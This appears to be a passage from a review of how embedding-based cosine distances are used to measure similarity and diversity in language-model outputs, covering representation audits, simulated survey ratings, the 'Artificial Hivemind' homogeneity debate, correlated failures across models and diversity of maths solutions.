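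Blair and colleagues note that they mainly tested whether an embedding ranks statements correctly for one person at a time, not whether a given distance means the same thing for different people. Diversity scores and transport costs need distances to be comparable in this way because they add up distances between many pairs. Some indirect evidence suggests that retraining improved the sizes of the distances too. In the three surveys with numerical ratings, the rank correlation between cosine and rating, pooled over participants, ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 for the original model and from 0.39 to 0.61 for the retrained one. Blair and colleagues also warn against basing binding decisions on any such embedding.

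### Audits that treat cosine as a person's utility

At citizens' assemblies and similar events, participants propose questions for a panel of experts, but there is only time for a few. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to audit how well the chosen questions represent everyone's interests. According to Blair and colleagues, the audit measures how much a participant values a question (their utility) by the cosine similarity between question embeddings. Ariel Procaccia is an author of both papers.

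The audit uses a concept called justified representation. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) gives a version of it for choosing a small set of statements. If a group is large enough to deserve its own statement, and all its members value the same statement at or above a certain level, then at least one member must be assigned to a chosen statement that they value at or above that level.

Suppose 100 participants have time for five questions, so any 20 people who want the same thing deserve one. Twenty of them want to ask, "Why is it safe to keep the reactor running?", but the organizers choose "Why is it unsafe to keep the reactor running?" The cosine between the two questions is 0.87, so if the audit requires at least 0.85, the group counts as represented. If the organizers had chosen a reworded version of the group's own question with a cosine of 0.82, the group would have counted as ignored.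 The reactor example and the required level are invented, but the two cosines are real and come from the example about religion and politics.

Such audits can still be useful. Blair and colleagues tested statements of opinion, and cosine may suit questions better. For example, people on both sides of a debate might want to know what a policy costs, and then a shared topic is a good reason to count someone as represented.

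An audit also deals with groups, and ordinary embeddings partly capture which people agree with each other. The researchers grouped Remesh participants by the embeddings of their comments. On average, people agreed with comments from their own group 5.6 percentage points more often than with other comments. The gap was 6.7 points with the retrained model and 6.6 with the projection, although the projection's advantage over the original embedding could easily be due to chance. Still, an audit that relies on cosine alone could miss that a group has been matched with its opponents' question. Organizers could check for this by asking some participants to vote on a sample of the questions and seeing whether cosine predicts their votes.

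### Turning free text into ratings

Opposing statements are also a problem when an evaluator uses embeddings to place free-text answers on a survey scale. The best-known method is semantic similarity rating, which Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) developed for market research in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They wanted language models to stand in for consumers and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a product. When asked for a number, the models nearly always gave 3, whereas most real people gave 4 or 5.

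They therefore gave the model a persona with details such as age and income, showed it a product and let it answer in a sentence or two. An embedding model compares this answer with five anchor sentences, one for each point on the scale. If s_r is the cosine similarity with the anchor for rating r, the probability of that rating is, in the basic version of the method,

p_r = (s_r − s_min) / Σ (s_k − s_min)

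where s_min is the lowest of the five similarities and the sum runs over all five ratings.

Suppose an answer has similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.56 with the anchors for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting the lowest similarity, 0.50, from each leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.06, which become probabilities of 0%, 10%, 24%, 38% and 29%, with an average rating of 3.9. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 18% and 21%, and the average would be 3.1. The subtraction is necessary because, as Maier and colleagues observe, the embedding of a sentence that calls a purchase very likely differs little from that of a sentence that calls it very unlikely.

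They compared the results with 57 surveys of 9,300 people about personal care products. One measure of success was the match between the human and simulated distributions, which is 1 minus the largest gap between their running totals. Like the Wasserstein distance on ordered options, it takes the order of the ratings into account. The other measure was whether the simulated consumers preferred the same products as people did. For this, the researchers correlated the products' average ratings and divided the result by the correlation between two random halves of the human participants, since no simulation could be expected to do much better than that. For GPT-4o, the results were:

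| How the rating was obtained | Match with human distribution | Share of attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| Model writes an answer, then rates it | 0.72 | 85% |
| Model writes an answer, embedding rates it | 0.88 | 90% |

The embedding method did best on both measures. But some of its advantage on the first measure may come from its formula, which spreads each answer over several ratings. The other two methods give each answer a single number. On a second question, about how relevant the product was, simulated consumers based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 91% of the attainable correlation when the model rated its own answers and 82% with embeddings. The embedding method still had the better match, at 0.81 against 0.62.

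### A close match with little information

When Maier and colleagues removed the personas, Gemini's match with the human distributions rose from 0.80 to 0.91. But its answers predicted much less well which products people preferred. Even with the best set of anchors, it reached only 50% of the attainable correlation, compared with 92% with personas.

This can happen because the products' average human ratings clustered tightly around 4.0. Suppose 80% of people would give one product a 4 or 5, and 74% would do so for another. A model that answers 77% for every product is only three percentage points off each time, but its answers don't show which product is more popular. Any distance between distributions would give that model a good score, so changing the distance wouldn't solve the problem. An evaluator could instead score the average human distribution as the answer to every question, and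 check whether the model does better.

The headline results also call for caution. The researchers work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, and the data came from a leading company in that market. They say the method needs no training data, but they adjusted the anchor sentences by hand to suit the same 57 surveys on which they report results. They acknowledge they don't know how well these anchors would work on other surveys.

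### Anchors and rescaling

The 2026 follow-up *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* tested the method on individual answers whose correct ratings were known. To handle the narrow range of cosines within one subject, only 0.05 to 0.10, it first stretched the five similarities so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. It then turned the stretched values ŝ into probabilities proportional to e^(ŝ/τ), where a smaller τ puts more of the probability on the highest similarity.

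One answer began with "Maybe", and its similarities with the five anchors ranged from 0.812 to 0.895. With τ = 0.2 and no stretching, the closest anchor would get only 1.5 times the probability of the furthest. After stretching, it gets about 148 times as much. The closest anchor, for a rating of 3, was the correct one. But stretching has the same effect when the similarities differ by only 0.005, so an answer unrelated to the question could also get a confident rating.

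The wording of the anchors affected accuracy more than the arithmetic did. The first set used standard survey phrases such as "I am very dissatisfied" and "I am very satisfied", which differ by only a few letters. The second used vivid descriptions, such as being "frustrated and angry the entire time". In a pilot with 17 answers, switching to the vivid descriptions raised the share of exactly correct ratings from 53% to 82%. Adding the survey question to each anchor lowered it to 65%. Both results fit the pattern in the hard triplets, since embeddings do not clearly separate anchors that share most of their words.

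On a larger set of 69 answers, the method got 65% to 67% exactly right with one embedding model and 77% with another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, got 87% right when asked directly for a rating. The embedding method's accuracy also varied by subject, from 90% for satisfaction to 33% for importance, though with only about ten answers on each.

In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 answers that were each meant to express a particular rating. When it then rated these answers itself, its ratings were too low by 0.23 points on average, while the embedding method's were too high by only 0.08. An evaluator who needs only the average would therefore get a less biased result from the embedding method. But the embedding method's errors had a standard deviation of 0.93 points, compared with 0.46 for Haiku's. Errors that large on a five-point scale could make a group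 of people who all hold the same opinion look divided.

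## Does the finding that language models give similar answers depend on the distance used?

The answer depends on which finding is meant. When one model is asked the same question many times, its answers are more alike than different people's answers. This holds under three embedding models and under a measure that only counts shared strings of characters. Researchers have done much less to test whether different models' answers are more alike than different people's. Whether models appear to be growing more alike over time depends on the distance. Whole-answer embeddings show them converging, while most of the other measures that changed show them moving apart.

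### The Artificial Hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence, and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS named it one of that year's four best papers. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Name one meaning of life". They chose 100 of these and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They embedded the answers with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and compared them by cosine similarity.

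They reported homogeneity both within and between models. When one model answered one prompt 50 times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. For comparison, answers to different prompts typically scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

The answers may have been similar because the prompts had few good answers. To check this, Jiang and colleagues showed 100 prompts from the larger collection to 86 people, with three people judging each prompt. A majority judged 89 of the prompts to be open-ended. Models' answers were only slightly less similar on prompts that at least one person thought had more than 20 reasonable answers, with an average similarity of 0.800 compared with 0.837 for the rest.

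Jiang and colleagues also pooled the answers of 25 models to each prompt and found that the 50 most similar to one another came from about eight models on average. If every model had a distinctive way of answering, all 50 should have come from one model. This statistic depends only on which answers are closest, so it would not change if an embedding model raised every cosine uniformly, as some do.

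### How similar should two answers to one question be?

A cosine of 0.8 is remarkable only if answers would normally score lower. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original comparison was far too easy. For example, it sets a blurb for an invented religion against an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. These share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any answers that stay on topic would look homogeneous by comparison, whether people or models wrote them. Using answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of the original models, they found that such pairs had a median cosine of about 0.11 and that only 0.05% scored above 0.8.

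They propose a harder reference distribution, made of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. For 50 prompts, they found such pairs by grouping the answers by their embeddings and taking pairs from different groups. For each of 15 prompts, they had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers and sort them by main idea, without using embeddings. The median cosine between paired answers was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second.

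| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, sorted by Claude | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, from *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |

The figures in the last row come from a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the ordinary method gave figures at least as high. The original pairs pass the 0.8 threshold about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, but they pass the 0.7 threshold only 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. The apparent size of the effect therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of threshold.

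Schaeffer and colleagues call what remains a residual effect, but it isn't small. Write P for the share of all pairs that pass the threshold, b for the share of different-idea pairs that pass, and w for the share of pairs that express the same idea. Even if every same-idea pair passes, P can't be more than w + (1 − w)b, so

w ≥ (P − b) / (1 − b)

With P = 0.612, at least 52% of the pairs must share an idea if b = 0.20, and at least 43% if b = 0.32. If the figures are comparable, the critique's own numbers imply a lot of repetition.

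The two sets of figures may not be fully comparable. According to Davey and colleagues, the original figures came from pairs written by the same model, whereas the different-idea pairs came from a pool of 43 models, so most were written by different ones. A model's habits of phrasing could push two of its answers above 0.8 even when the ideas differ, which would lower the minimum. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such an effect in answers to different prompts and found almost none, with a cosine of 0.111 within a model and 0.109 between models. They acknowledge that style might matter more when the topic is the same.

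Sharing an idea half the time would also be unremarkable if people did so too, and people do give the same answer when a question has an obvious one. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot on three prompts, but discarded them because they suspected that a language model had written most of the answers they paid for.

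The statistic about the 50 most similar answers has the same weakness. If the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models, so the observed eight is closer to the result for completely distinct models than for identical ones. But nobody knows how many of 25 people would appear in such a set.

### Two clusters, or one river

The most famous example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers in two dimensions and described two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models, then had Claude record what each answer compared time to, both for these models and for 43 of the original ones. An answer can contain more than one comparison.

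| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The answers have one dominant image and many rare ones, so the description of two clusters is wrong. But the correction makes the models look more repetitive, at least on this prompt. Among the newer models' answers that used a single metaphor, 85% used the river. The effective number of images was 1.86.

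We can't determine from embeddings how many different images the answers use. Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on the original models' answers, nine-tenths of which mention a river, and found 42 clusters with one method, five with another and four with the third. Clusters in an embedding can reflect wording, length or layout as well as ideas, so neither 42 clusters nor two blobs on a plot are good evidence of how many ideas there are. The plot's two dimensions also captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the newer answers.

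The result also depends on the formula used to measure variety. Schaeffer and colleagues compared "time" with 11 other topics, including love, silence and the Internet. Time was the least varied of the 12 when measured by the average similarity of each model's answers, but it was among the two most varied by two measures that count how many directions the embeddings spread in. One of these measures is effective rank, which is closely related to the Vendi Score. It is calculated by subtracting the average embedding, which removes what the answers have in common, and then measuring how evenly the remaining variation is divided among directions. Shrinking all the remaining differences to a tenth of their size would leave the effective rank unchanged. A set of nearly identical answers can therefore score as highly varied if the small differences between them point in many directions.

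Time was also a favourable example for the hivemind argument. When Claude sorted the answers on all 12 topics by main idea, time was again one of the least varied. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that keeps using it may be copying people accurately.

### Asking for something less obvious

Jiang and colleagues found that a different way of sampling words left most of the similarity in place, and concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. Neutral rewording of the prompts also made little difference, lowering the average similarity between answers from 0.821 to 0.781 in a test on 30 prompts.

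Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the prompts to ask for originality. One version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another asked it to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. They tested five such versions on 12 topics and 15 models, and each beat the plain prompt on most combinations of topic and embedding-based measure. The poet version raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120.

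With the poet version, a measure based on embeddings nearly tripled, but when Claude sorted the answers by main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance. The average distance between different models' answers, as opposed to within each model's answers, did not increase.

The count may be too low, though. Claude couldn't assign a main idea to 20% of the answers to the plain prompt, or to between 39% and 45% of the answers to the strongest rewordings. Some of these answers may have contained new ideas, and others may just have been unclear. Among the answers Claude could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, which suggests the rewordings did move some answers away from it. The argument against Jiang and colleagues' conclusion holds in any case, because the failure of one sampling method doesn't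 show that every method short of retraining would fail.

### One set of answers, 25 measures

Qiu and colleagues, whose annotators found whole-answer embeddings a weak guide to similarity in meaning, also measured how alike the answers of 18 models are. Most were smaller models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers used 279 open-ended prompts, after removing instructions about style or format that would have made the answers look alike, and kept at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. They compared the answers using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style.

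The measures have different scales, so the researchers converted each one into a normalized score. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers to the same prompt from one model (D_same) and from different models (D_different). They also calculated the average distance between random answers to any prompts (D_random). The score is

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

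N is 1 if answers from different models are as close together as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers. The table shows six of the measures. Sentence matching and the two word-overlap measures, ROUGE-L and BLEU, work as they did in the annotation study.

| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
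| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Type of opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

The embedding gives the highest score of all 25 measures. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are similar in meaning but worded differently, and that embeddings alone can overstate how alike they are. An evaluator who used only the first row would think that switching models barely changes the answer, even though headers or opening phrases make the models easy to tell apart.

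The 0.905 owes a lot to the random pairs, however. These mostly answer different prompts, so they are the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. Their average distance of 0.895 is a cosine of about 0.1. Suppose the reference were instead pairs of answers to the same prompt with different ideas, and that these had an average distance of 0.30. The embedding's score would then be

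(0.30 − 0.176) / (0.30 − 0.101) = 0.62

This is only an illustration, because the 0.30 comes from results with a different embedding model. The raw distances also show a less dramatic contrast. Different models' answers are 74% further apart than one model's repeated answers by the embedding, but only 12% further apart by BLEU or ROUGE-L. That comparison is biased in the other direction, because a BLEU distance of 0.837 can't increase much before reaching its maximum of 1.

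Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that random pairs aren't a strict upper limit for every measure, and they use N only to rank the measures. A harder reference would lower the word-overlap scores too, so the ranking might well stay the same, but a value of 0.905 doesn't mean that models are 90% alike.

### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the same 100 prompts as Jiang and colleagues and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original uses of ordinary objects such as a shoe. Each model answered each prompt once. They divided the models into nine groups by release date and used the MiniLM embedding to measure the cosine distance between answers from different companies' models within each group.

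On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 ordinary prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers reran the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the distance fell every time on both sets of prompts.

These reruns can't detect a problem with the distance itself. For the Alternate Uses Task, Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as a single text, so pooling could make longer lists look more alike. Suppose a list's embedding is the average of the embeddings of its k items, and any two items have a cosine of s, whether or not they come from the same list. The cosine between two lists is then

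ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

With s = 0.2, two lists of four items have a cosine of 0.5, and two lists of six have a cosine of 0.6. The distance falls from 0.50 to 0.40, about as much as it did in the study, even though the items are just as varied. Length therefore needs checking, although this example doesn't show that newer models wrote longer lists. Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and include response length among the checks still to be done. Embedding each use separately would help.

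Qiu and colleagues examined the trend with all 25 of their measures. For each of five model families, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, they took one model per year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between repeated answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17 of them, so newer models repeat themselves more. The distance between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures and rose on 14.

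The two studies don't contradict each other on embeddings. Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10.0%. But their other measures of content went the other way:

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whole-answer embedding | −10.0% |
| Sentence matching | +9.6% |
| ROUGE-L | +3.2% |
| BLEU | +1.2% |

The first two rows use the same embedding model on the same answers, but a researcher who embeds whole answers would report that models are converging, while one who embeds sentences would report that they are diverging. Sentence matching agreed better with people's ratings of meaning in the earlier annotation study, which is some reason to prefer it. However, length may explain part of the difference. The gap in length between models' answers grew by 31.5%, and a long answer will contain sentences that have no good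 match in a short one. Those unmatched sentences could add new content or just elaborate on the same points.

The count of 14 out of 21 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it gives a change in closing phrases, where the distance between models rose by 169%, the same weight as a change in meaning. Some measures also overlap, such as whether an answer uses lists and how many list items it has, and both showed models converging. A different selection of measures would give a different count. There were also only 15 models, which varied in size and design from year to year, so the results are better evidence about these releases than about the industry as a whole.

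All the content measures did show models' answers becoming more alike during one stage of training. Qiu and colleagues followed two openly documented models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the steps that turn a raw language model into a chatbot. The embedding distance between the two models was 0.252 after they had learned to imitate example answers, and 0.172 after further training on which of two answers people or other models preferred. Sentence matching, BLEU and ROUGE-L also showed their answers becoming more alike after the imitation step. The comparison covers only two models, but the choice of distance can't explain this result as easily as it can explain the trend across years.

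### A comparison with people

Davey and colleagues add the human comparison that the original study lacked, in 13 languages. They gave 390 prompts, 30 per language, to 23 models and collected 50 answers from each. Using the same OpenAI embedding model as Jiang and colleagues, they found that repeated answers from one model had an average cosine similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people to the same prompts.

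They then repeated the test with two other embedding models and with a measure that doesn't use embeddings. This measure lists every string of four characters in each text, then divides the number of strings the two texts share by the number that appear in either. For example, "river" contains "rive" and "iver", and "rivers" contains both of these plus "vers", so the two words score 2/3.

| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap |
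|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 embedding | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3 embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| Shared four-character strings | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |

The gap was positive in all 13 languages on every measure. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could have made them look more alike, so Davey and colleagues cut every text to its first 500 characters and remeasured the gap. It barely changed, at 0.134 for BGE-M3 and 0.138 for shared strings. Cutting the texts could introduce another bias, because a model tends to open its answers the same way each time, but the gap was also there with the full texts. This is strong evidence that the finding isn't an artifact of one embedding.

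The human answers came from OpenAssistant2, a public collection of conversations that about 13,500 volunteers wrote for training chatbots. Each prompt usually had only about three human answers. The volunteers aren't a representative sample of speakers of these languages, and some may have imitated a helpful assistant instead of answering as themselves. Some may also have pasted in text from a chatbot, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of their own participants. Either would probably make the human answers more alike, so the true gap could be larger. But if some volunteers put in more effort than others, their answers would differ in length and detail, which would make the human answers look more varied without adding ideas.

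The comparison is also between one model and several people. A person who answered the same question 50 times would presumably repeat a lot, but nobody can ask a person afresh each time. Davey and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same chatbot. That is a good reason to care about the gap, but it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than one person would.

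The size of the gap in each language is less certain than its existence. With the OpenAI embedding, the gap ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian. Basque had the smallest gap on every measure, but the order of the other 12 languages depended on the type of measure. The embedding models produced similar rankings, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.85, but their correlation with the character-based measure was only 0.38 and could have been due to chance. The two approaches would therefore give different lists of which languages need more varied models.

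Comparing pairs of different models with pairs of different people is a fairer test, and it gives a smaller gap. Two models' answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.750, 0.093 higher than the average for two people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were, and the eight exceptions all involved very small models that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English. Models were more alike than people in 12 languages, but people were more alike in Basque.

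Davey and colleagues tested this between-model result with only the OpenAI embedding. In that embedding, model answers with different ideas already had a median cosine of 0.70 or more, above the human average of 0.657, so a gap of 0.093 is small enough for shared style to matter. The 0.70 and 0.657 figures aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts and languages differ. Davey and colleagues have already embedded all 448,500 model answers with the other two embedding models, so they could repeat the between-model comparison without generating new text.

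## What changes when the embedding model is swapped or left out?

Swapping the embedding model usually changes the size of a result but not its direction. Leaving embeddings out is a stricter test of the result, because embedding models are trained in similar ways and can miss the same things.

### Shared mistakes among 38 models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which language models make the same mistakes. This matters when one model checks another, because a checker that makes the same mistake won't catch it. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured the distance between the two models in each of the 703 pairs. They then checked whether more distant pairs gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

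One of their distances was the usual average cosine distance between embeddings. The other uses file compression. If C(x) is the size of answer x after compression, and xy is the two answers joined together, then

distance = [ C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)) ] / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If the second answer is a copy of the first, joining them adds almost nothing to the compressed size, and the distance is close to 0. The answers' length and mix of characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each answer and removed the part of the distance that was predictable from the shuffled versions. The remainder, called the compression score here, reflects how the text is ordered.

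The three embedding models used to compute cosine distances ranked the 703 model pairs similarly, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. The table shows how each distance measure correlated with shared wrong answers after controlling for the paired models' accuracy. A negative number means that more distant pairs shared fewer mistakes.

| Measure | MiniLM | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
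| Semantic distance alone | −0.019 | −0.093 | −0.106 |
| Compression score, semantic distance held fixed | −0.216 | −0.128 | −0.106 |
| Semantic distance, compression score held fixed | +0.160 | +0.054 | +0.024 |

Semantic distance alone does not predict shared mistakes when it is computed with MiniLM. Replacing MiniLM with Qwen3 makes it a weak but useful predictor and halves the estimate for the compression score.

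Such similar rankings can give such different estimates because the two kinds of distance overlap. Write c for the compression score, s for semantic distance and f for shared failure. The correlation between c and f with s held fixed is

(r_cf − r_cs × r_sf) / √( (1 − r_cs²)(1 − r_sf²) )

The compression score alone has a correlation of −0.148 with shared failure. Its correlation with semantic distance is 0.79 for MiniLM and 0.84 for Qwen3. Semantic distance has a correlation with shared failure of −0.019 for MiniLM and −0.106 for Qwen3. When semantic distance is controlled for, the numerator of the partial correlation is −0.148 + 0.79 × 0.019 = −0.133 with MiniLM and −0.148 + 0.84 × 0.106 = −0.059 with Qwen3. The partial correlations are then −0.22 and −0.11, which almost exactly match the published figures. Most of the drop in strength comes from a change of less than 0.09 in the correlation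 between semantic distance and shared failure.

The compression score adds information with all three embeddings, since its estimate is always negative and every 95% interval excludes zero. In a version that removes each model's typical distance from all the others, the estimate doesn't shrink (−0.257, −0.279 and −0.248). It is less certain that the compression score predicts failure better than semantic distance, because the interval for the difference between the two includes zero with Qwen3. MiniLM also processes only the first 256 tokens of an answer, while the other two embeddings process nearly all of it, so the comparison with MiniLM may have been unfair to semantic distance.

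Leaving out the embedding model means choosing a compressor instead. The main results use PPMd, and the association is weaker with the more familiar gzip and bzip2.

### A slope that nearly triples, or more than quadruples

In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) studied how variety changes when developers fine-tune a raw language model into an assistant. Fine-tuning makes the next token more predictable, and the researchers asked how strongly the remaining uncertainty is linked to differences in meaning.

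The researchers used three model families, before and after fine-tuning, to generate 100 answers to each of 100 prompts in maths, coding, sentence completion and story writing. They then regressed the mean pairwise distance between answers on the average uncertainty per token, controlling for length. The slopes below show how much the log-odds of the diversity score rise when uncertainty increases by one standard deviation.

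| How they measured diversity | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT embedding, search prefix | 0.688 | 2.011 | 2.92 |
| ModernBERT embedding, clustering prefix | 0.515 | 1.621 | 3.15 |
| E5-Mistral embedding | 0.295 | 1.356 | 4.60 |
| Vendi Score | 0.576 | 1.615 | 2.81 |
| Groups made by a language model | 0.659 | 1.104 | 1.68 |

A prefix is a short label in front of each text that indicates what the vector will be used for. The ratio here changed little with the prefix but a lot with the embedding model. The slope rises with fine-tuning in every row, including the last, which uses no embeddings, but the paper's headline claim that fine-tuning "nearly triples" the slope depends on the measure. The last row comes from a somewhat different regression, which may partly explain its lower ratio.

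Comparisons between tasks were less stable. With the clustering prefix, coding and maths answers were more varied than sentence completions of the same uncertainty and length, but with E5-Mistral they were less varied. All four differences were statistically significant. Choosing one reasonable embedding over another would therefore reverse an evaluator's conclusion about which tasks produce more varied answers.

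### A map that looks the same

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models openings with no topic, such as "Actually," and collected 256,000 continuations. They embedded the continuations with a Qwen3 model and plotted them on a two-dimensional map, where each model family's continuations clustered in different regions. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, wrote mostly about programming and maths, and Meta's Llama about literature and other liberal arts. The map looked much the same when they used another developer's embedding model.

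The two maps are weak evidence of stability, because they were compared by eye and a plotting setting was changed on the second to make the comparison easier. The topic labels are better evidence. Three language models labelled the same sample of about 33,000 texts, and any two of them agreed on 72% to 75% of the labels. By each model's labels, more than half of GPT-OSS's texts were about programming or maths. Embeddings also capture topic better than anything else, so findings about topic are the most likely to hold when the embedding model is swapped.

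In other swaps too, the order of results and the sign of effects are often stable, while levels and effect sizes are less so. Su and colleagues' four families of diversity measures kept their order on EmbDivBench. Davey and colleagues found a gap between models and people in all 13 languages under every measure, although the size of the gap varied. Exceptions to this stability tend to involve small effects, or effects that remain after controlling for a closely related variable.

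### Why agreement between embeddings isn't enough

Two embedding models can give similar distances because they share the same error. Suppose that stance accounts for 30% of the variation in each model's distances, topic and wording for 60%, and quirks of that model for 10%. The two sets of distances share 90% of their variation, so they correlate at 0.9, but each correlates with stance at only √0.3 ≈ 0.55. A third model with the same training goals would probably give similar distances too. Such shared errors are likely because training on the usual text pairs rewards a shared topic far more than a shared opinion.

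A more optimistic explanation for the agreement is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way because they all learn from the same underlying reality. Part of their evidence was that larger language models and image models agree more about which items are close neighbours. On this view, agreement between embedding models is a sign that they capture something real.

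Critics, including Gröger and colleagues in 2026, argue that common measures of agreement rise with a network's size even when the networks being compared aren't really similar. After they corrected for this, agreement between models about which items are neighbours remained, but most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. That result would be more useful for ranking items than for averaging distances. Even full convergence wouldn't settle which distance to use, because texts can differ in topic, wording and stance, and a shared geometry could still give stance very little weight.

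### Five embeddings and three tiers of maths problems

Maths is a good place to look for a shared blind spot, because two correct solutions can look different but use the same method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* counts two solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees applied this definition to 80 pairs of solutions. Each pair got two independent labels, which matched for 80% of pairs overall and 91% in algebra, but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability.

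The researchers then had GPT-5.2 sort a much larger number of solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, and on 62 of the 64 where both annotators had agreed. With these groups they built a test in which a diversity measure scores two sets of four correct solutions and should give the higher score to the set with more approaches:

| Tier | Approaches in one set | Approaches in the other |
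|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

Guessing would be right half the time. Each problem had 500 comparisons, and the number of problems ranged from 57 to 178, depending on the tier and on which model wrote the solutions.

Cosine distance did well in Tier 1 but much worse in Tiers 2 and 3. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the original Qwen3 embedding model with each of four others, two general-purpose and two built for computer code. An evaluator could therefore use any of the five embedding models to detect that a model always solves a problem in one way, but not to tell whether it uses three ways or four.

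One likely reason is that solutions to the same problem share a lot of material, such as restated conditions and standard first steps. The typical word overlap was 61%. Another likely reason is that rewording moves solutions apart. When the researchers rewrote solutions with changes as small as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, pairs that used the same approach ended up further apart than pairs that used different ones. On individual pairs, cosine distance did worse than counting shared two-word sequences, whichever of three models had written the solutions.

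The blind spot matters more when developers use the distance as a training reward. DQO, for example, rewards a model for giving correct solutions whose embeddings are spread out. The researchers estimated how many different approaches appear among 16 correct solutions. A small Qwen model averaged 2.30 approaches before training. Over three training runs, it averaged 1.69 with DQO and 1.71 with ordinary training, so rewarding spread-out embeddings preserved no more variety of methods than ordinary training did.

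### Deciding directly what counts as the same

Another option is to skip distances and sort answers into groups. Someone then has to say what belongs in a group.

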